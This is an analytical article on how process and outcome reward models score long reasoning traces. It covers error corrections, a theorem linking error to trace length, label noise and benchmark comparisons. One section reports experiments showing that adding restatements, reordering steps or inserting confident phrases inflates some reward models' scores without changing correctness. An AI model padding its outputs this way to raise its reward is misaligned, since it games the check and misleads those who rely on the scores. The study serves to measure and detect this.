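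In practice, false alarms probably cluster, because a PRM that scores one step low for its style may score its neighbours low too. In the extreme case, the PRM would flag every step in 2% of flawless traces and none in the rest, so 98% would pass at any length. The true effect should lie between this case and the one where false alarms are independent. DeltaBench can't measure this effect because it evaluates sections separately.

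### The gap between an error and its correction

In the six-step trace about multiples of 3 and 5, the correction comes two steps after the false total, but in a reasoning model's trace it may come thousands of tokens later. To score a correction well, the PRM has to connect it, like the remark about double counting, with the claim it corrects, and most training data stops before any correction appears.

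None of the experiments covered so far varies the number of steps between an error and its correction while keeping everything else constant, but this would be easy to do. One could take a trace with a corrected error and make two versions, adding the same ten sound, unrelated steps before the error in one and between the error and its correction in the other. Both versions would be equally long, with the correction at the same position. If the PRM scores the correction lower in the second version, the larger gap between error and correction must be the cause.

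### Four kinds of reward model in 14 subjects

Lee and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on the number of steps. They trained four kinds of reward model from the same language models. Two are classifiers, an ORM and a PRM. The other two are generative, which means that they write a critique before giving a verdict. The generative ORM's critique ends with "Yes" or "No" to the question of whether the answer is correct. Its score is

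P(Yes) / [ P(Yes) + P(No) ]

averaged over ten critiques in most tests. The generative PRM judges one step at a time. In its training examples, the critique stops at the first incorrect step and then answers "No" for the whole solution. A generative PRM that works exactly as designed would therefore reject every solution with a corrected error, however short.

The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, including law, health and engineering. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote about 84,000 training solutions to 5,750 questions, and a larger Llama model marked the first bad step in each solution. Five models wrote the solutions to the 2,063 test questions. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly with 16 solutions per question. The reward models were based on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1.

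| Writer of the solutions | Majority vote | Classifier ORM | Classifier PRM | Generative ORM | Generative PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 |

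The generative ORM beats the next best model by two to five points. The two classifiers are nearly tied. Lee and colleagues call the generative PRM uncompetitive, which is too harsh here because it beats the classifier PRM for two of the five writers. The generative PRM falls further behind with fewer candidates. With four solutions from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it scored 58.9, compared with 61.2 for the classifier PRM.

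In mathematics, Lee and colleagues trained the models on PRM800K and got the more familiar result. The classifier PRM did better than the classifier ORM, and the generative ORM was only slightly ahead of the generative PRM.

The multi-subject solutions come from ordinary instruction-tuned models and are mostly short. When Lee and colleagues grouped solutions by length, five of their eight groups had six steps or fewer, and the group with the longest solutions started at 14 steps. The study therefore provides little evidence about traces as long as those of R1 or QwQ.

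The classifier PRM's results in the table use the minimum step score, but the researchers also tried the other aggregation rules. The minimum was the best rule or within 0.03 points of the best for every writer, while the mean was up to 2.5 points worse. If accumulated false alarms were the main problem, the mean or the last step should have done better than the minimum. False alarms apparently don't add up enough to matter much on solutions this short, but the ranking of the rules could easily be different on traces of 100 steps.

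### A theorem about risk and length

Lee and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that PRMs become less accurate as solutions get longer. Let u_t be the true probability that step t is correct if all earlier steps are, and let û_t be the PRM's estimate. If the PRM multiplies its estimates, the logarithm of its score is off by

Δ = Σ_t ( log û_t − log u_t )

The argument is that small errors in this sum pile up faster than they cancel. Lee and colleagues subtract the average error at each step and make these assumptions about the random part that remains:

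- Averaged over the steps, its variance is at least σ².
- Errors at steps more than k apart are uncorrelated.
- Errors at closer steps can offset each other only to a limited extent, with a covariance no lower than −ρ.
- σ² is greater than 2kρ.

It follows that the expected squared error grows at least in proportion to the number of steps:

E[Δ²] ≥ (σ² − 2kρ) · T

For example, if σ² is 0.01, k is 2 and ρ is 0.001, the bound grows by 0.006 per step. A typical score would then be off by a factor of at least 1.2 at 7 steps, 1.5 at 26 and 2.2 at 100. For a generative PRM, the randomness of the sampled critique adds a term τ² inside the brackets. For an ORM, the theorem's upper limit on the error doesn't depend on T.

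In the first version of their paper, Lee and colleagues required some noise at every step. The revised version requires it only on average, which is more realistic because a PRM may score a line of simple algebra almost perfectly.

However, the theorem excludes traces that recover from a mistake, because Lee and colleagues assume that a correct final step implies that all earlier steps were correct. They also partly build in the contrast with ORMs by assuming that the variance of an ORM's error has a limit that doesn't depend on trace length, though an ORM might well become less accurate on a trace of 100 steps. The proof concerns the product, while their experiments use the minimum.

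Their data support the theorem only in part. When they classified solutions as right or wrong, both PRMs lost more accuracy than the ORMs as the number of steps rose. They also calculated, across the 14 subjects, the correlation between the average number of steps and each model's improvement over majority voting in Best-of-N:

| Reward model | Correlation with average number of steps |
|---|---|
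| Classifier ORM | 0.316 |
| Classifier PRM | −0.058 |
| Generative ORM | 0.399 |
| Generative PRM | −0.608 |

With only 14 subjects, a correlation must be stronger than about ±0.53 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Only the generative PRM's correlation is that strong. The classifier PRM shows almost no correlation, even though the theorem also applies to it.

### Too few long solutions in training

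The generative PRM may also do badly on long solutions because it learned from few of them. Lee and colleagues kept a training critique only if it agreed with the labels at every step up to the first error. Long solutions have more steps where a critique can disagree with the labels, so the filter removed a disproportionate share of them. Lee and colleagues kept 28% of the generative PRM's critiques overall and only 13.5% in engineering. They kept 51% of the generative ORM's critiques overall, because those only had to give the right final verdict.

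The researchers measured the mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, which here is the average number of steps by which one would have to lengthen or shorten the training solutions to match the lengths in the test set. The distance was 0.2 before filtering. After filtering, it was 0.5 for the generative ORM and 3.1 for the generative PRM. The larger the distance in a subject, the less the generative PRM improved on majority voting, with a correlation of −0.625. The improvement has almost the same correlation with the number of steps, so the data don't show how much of the effect comes from the difficulty of long solutions and how much from their scarcity in training.

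Loosening the filter to reduce the mismatch raised the share of critiques kept to 45.5% and cut the distance from 3.1 to 2.0. But accuracy with 16 solutions from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose only from 64.3 to 64.8, compared with 70.0 for the generative ORM. Scarcity therefore doesn't seem to explain most of the gap, although the looser filter removed only part of the mismatch. The generative ORM also had almost twice as many training critiques, about 172,000 compared with 94,000.

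### Random label errors

Lee and colleagues suspected that labels written by a language model were another cause, so they simulated wrong labels in PRM800K. They varied the share of solutions with noisy labels and the probability of flipping each step label in those solutions. As the noise increased, the classifier PRM became much worse at judging GSM8K solutions, while the generative PRM was less affected.

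The first-error rule probably makes this kind of noise more harmful in long solutions. The researchers' loss function leaves out every step after the first one labelled wrong. If they applied the rule after flipping the labels, a single flip in a flawless solution would also remove every label after it. With a flip rate of 10%, a flawless 7-step solution would keep about 5 labels on average, while a 26-step one would keep only about 9.

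Random flips are a crude model of the mistakes a language model makes, which tend to fall on difficult steps. In a more direct test, Gemini 2.0 Flash relabeled the multi-subject training data, replacing about 60% of the step labels. This raised the classifier PRM's accuracy with 16 solutions from 65.6 to 66.6, a much smaller gain than switching to a generative ORM produced.

### Short solutions that recover from an error

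Lee and colleagues also tested the models on ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer, which make up 15.3% of the benchmark. Both kinds of PRM did particularly badly on them. Increasing model size from 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters improved the ORMs but made the PRMs worse. Lee and colleagues suggest that larger PRMs learn more thoroughly that nothing after an error counts.

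As in Yang's paired test, every solution should be accepted, so a PRM that found every error and took the minimum of its step scores would get zero. The larger PRMs may therefore have done worse because they were better at finding errors. Length is an unlikely cause, since ProcessBench solutions average fewer than ten steps. The labels and the aggregation rule are more likely causes.

The ORMs might have passed the test by matching the final answer to a memorised one. To check this, the researchers replaced all steps except the last with steps from other solutions. The ORMs' F1 dropped sharply, and more so for the 7-billion-parameter models. The ORMs evidently use the earlier steps, but this doesn't prove that they detect corrections, because a model that only detected inconsistency between steps would show the same drop.

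### A lead that grows on harder problems

Yang and colleagues did study long traces. They report that their PRM's advantage in Best-of-64 over the average of five other PRMs grows from 0.4 points on grade-school problems to 8.0 points on AIME, and conclude that their method is particularly effective on problems that require extended reasoning. The last column compares their PRM with the best of the five, using the scores Yang and colleagues published.

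| Problems | Steps | Reflection words | Reflection words per 1,000 tokens | Lead over the average | Lead over the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 6.9 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| MATH500 | 13.1 | 5.7 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 17.8 | 8.3 | 1.0 | 7.1 | 5.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 25.8 | 12.0 | 0.9 | 8.0 | 0.0 |

The steady growth does not continue in the last column. On AIME, the new PRM and MathShepherd-7B both solved 8 of the 30 problems. The 8.0-point lead over the average equals between two and three problems.

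Even the growth in the lead over the average can't be attributed to length alone. Traces for harder problems have more tokens, steps and reflection words, such as "rethink" and "reconsider". The number of reflection words per 1,000 tokens hardly changes, so in these data the amount of reflection grows roughly in proportion to length. Difficulty also increases with length, and harder problems leave more room for improvement. Most of the PRMs already scored about 95% on GSM8K, so no method could have gained 8 points there.

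Differences in context window could also explain part of the lead that Yang and colleagues' PRM has over the average. That lead jumps between GSM8K, where the average trace fits in 4,096 tokens, and MATH500, where it doesn't. Their PRM was trained on sequences more than twice that long, so if they cut the traces off at each PRM's limit, it could have scored more of each trace. They could check this by comparing the PRMs only on MATH500 traces of fewer than 4,096 tokens, some with corrected errors and some without.

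### Adding steps without changing the answer

Editing a solution can change the number of steps while keeping the problem the same. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) did this with 4,687 solutions by Llama-3-70B-Instruct to school and competition problems. They had the model rewrite about half of them to include an error that leads to a wrong answer. Then they edited every solution in ways that should not affect whether it is correct, by adding sentences that restate the progress so far, swapping steps that don't depend on each other, or inserting confident phrases such as "clearly" and "by definition".

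Each solution's score is the mean of its step scores. In each cell of the table, the first number is the drop in the correlation between score and correctness, and the second is the share of solutions whose score rose by more than 10%.

| PRM | Correlation before editing | Restatements added | Steps reordered | Confident phrases added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 0.381 | 0.128; 22.4% | 0.152; 32.8% | 0.011; 6.5% |
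| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.434 | 0.089; 47.6% | 0.035; 21.5% | 0.015; 13.9% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | 0.412 | 0.048; 11.8% | 0.115; 30.2% | 0.020; 9.5% |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 0.395 | 0.093; 38.8% | 0.049; 15.1% | 0.010; 8.1% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-8B | 0.100 | −0.059; 1.9% | −0.014; 1.4% | 0.002; 2.8% |

Restatements affected the Qwen and DeepSeek models most, while reordering affected Math-Shepherd and Skywork most. The RLHFlow model's scores barely correlated with correctness even before these changes, so the correlation had little room to fall. For Math-Shepherd, Shihab and colleagues also report average score changes of −0.027 with restatements, +0.021 with reordering and −0.003 with confident phrases.

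A short calculation shows how extra steps can raise a score. If a solution has k steps with an average score of r, and someone adds m steps with an average score of s, the mean changes by

m / (k + m) · (s − r)

Adding four restatements that each score 0.95 to eight steps that average 0.70 raises the mean to 0.78, an increase of 12%. The same four steps leave the minimum unchanged and lower the product, so additional steps can help or hurt a solution depending on the aggregation rule. These calculations assume that the scores of the original steps stay fixed, but inserted text becomes part of the input for every later step and may change those scores too.

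The content of the added steps evidently matters more than their number. When Shihab and colleagues added neutral filler to the solutions instead of restatements, Math-Shepherd's correlation fell by only 0.012, less than a tenth of the drop with restatements. This matters for reasoning models, which often restate earlier results. If a solution contains an error, a restatement may repeat the false result, and a PRM that scores the repetition highly would raise the wrong solution's mean score.

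Reordering does not change the number of steps or, in principle, the logic, so its effect has to come from position or context. However, some of the new orders were probably faulty, which would justify a lower score for those solutions. Human reviewers judged 11.3% of the reordered solutions in a sample to be invalid, but the researchers removed only 313 of the original 5,000 solutions for all reasons combined.

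None of these solutions comes from a reasoning model, and their inserted errors are never corrected, so the experiment doesn't show how added steps affect a trace that corrects its own error. To detect padded solutions, Shihab and colleagues tried subtracting 0.02 from a solution's score for each step, which caught 13% of the solutions with added restatements and wrongly flagged 4% of unedited ones. This simple remedy is risky for traces that correct themselves. If a developer ranked reasoning traces with the same penalty, an average AIME trace of 26 steps would lose 0.52 points on a scale from 0 to 1, and each additional step spent correcting an error would lower its score by another 0.02.
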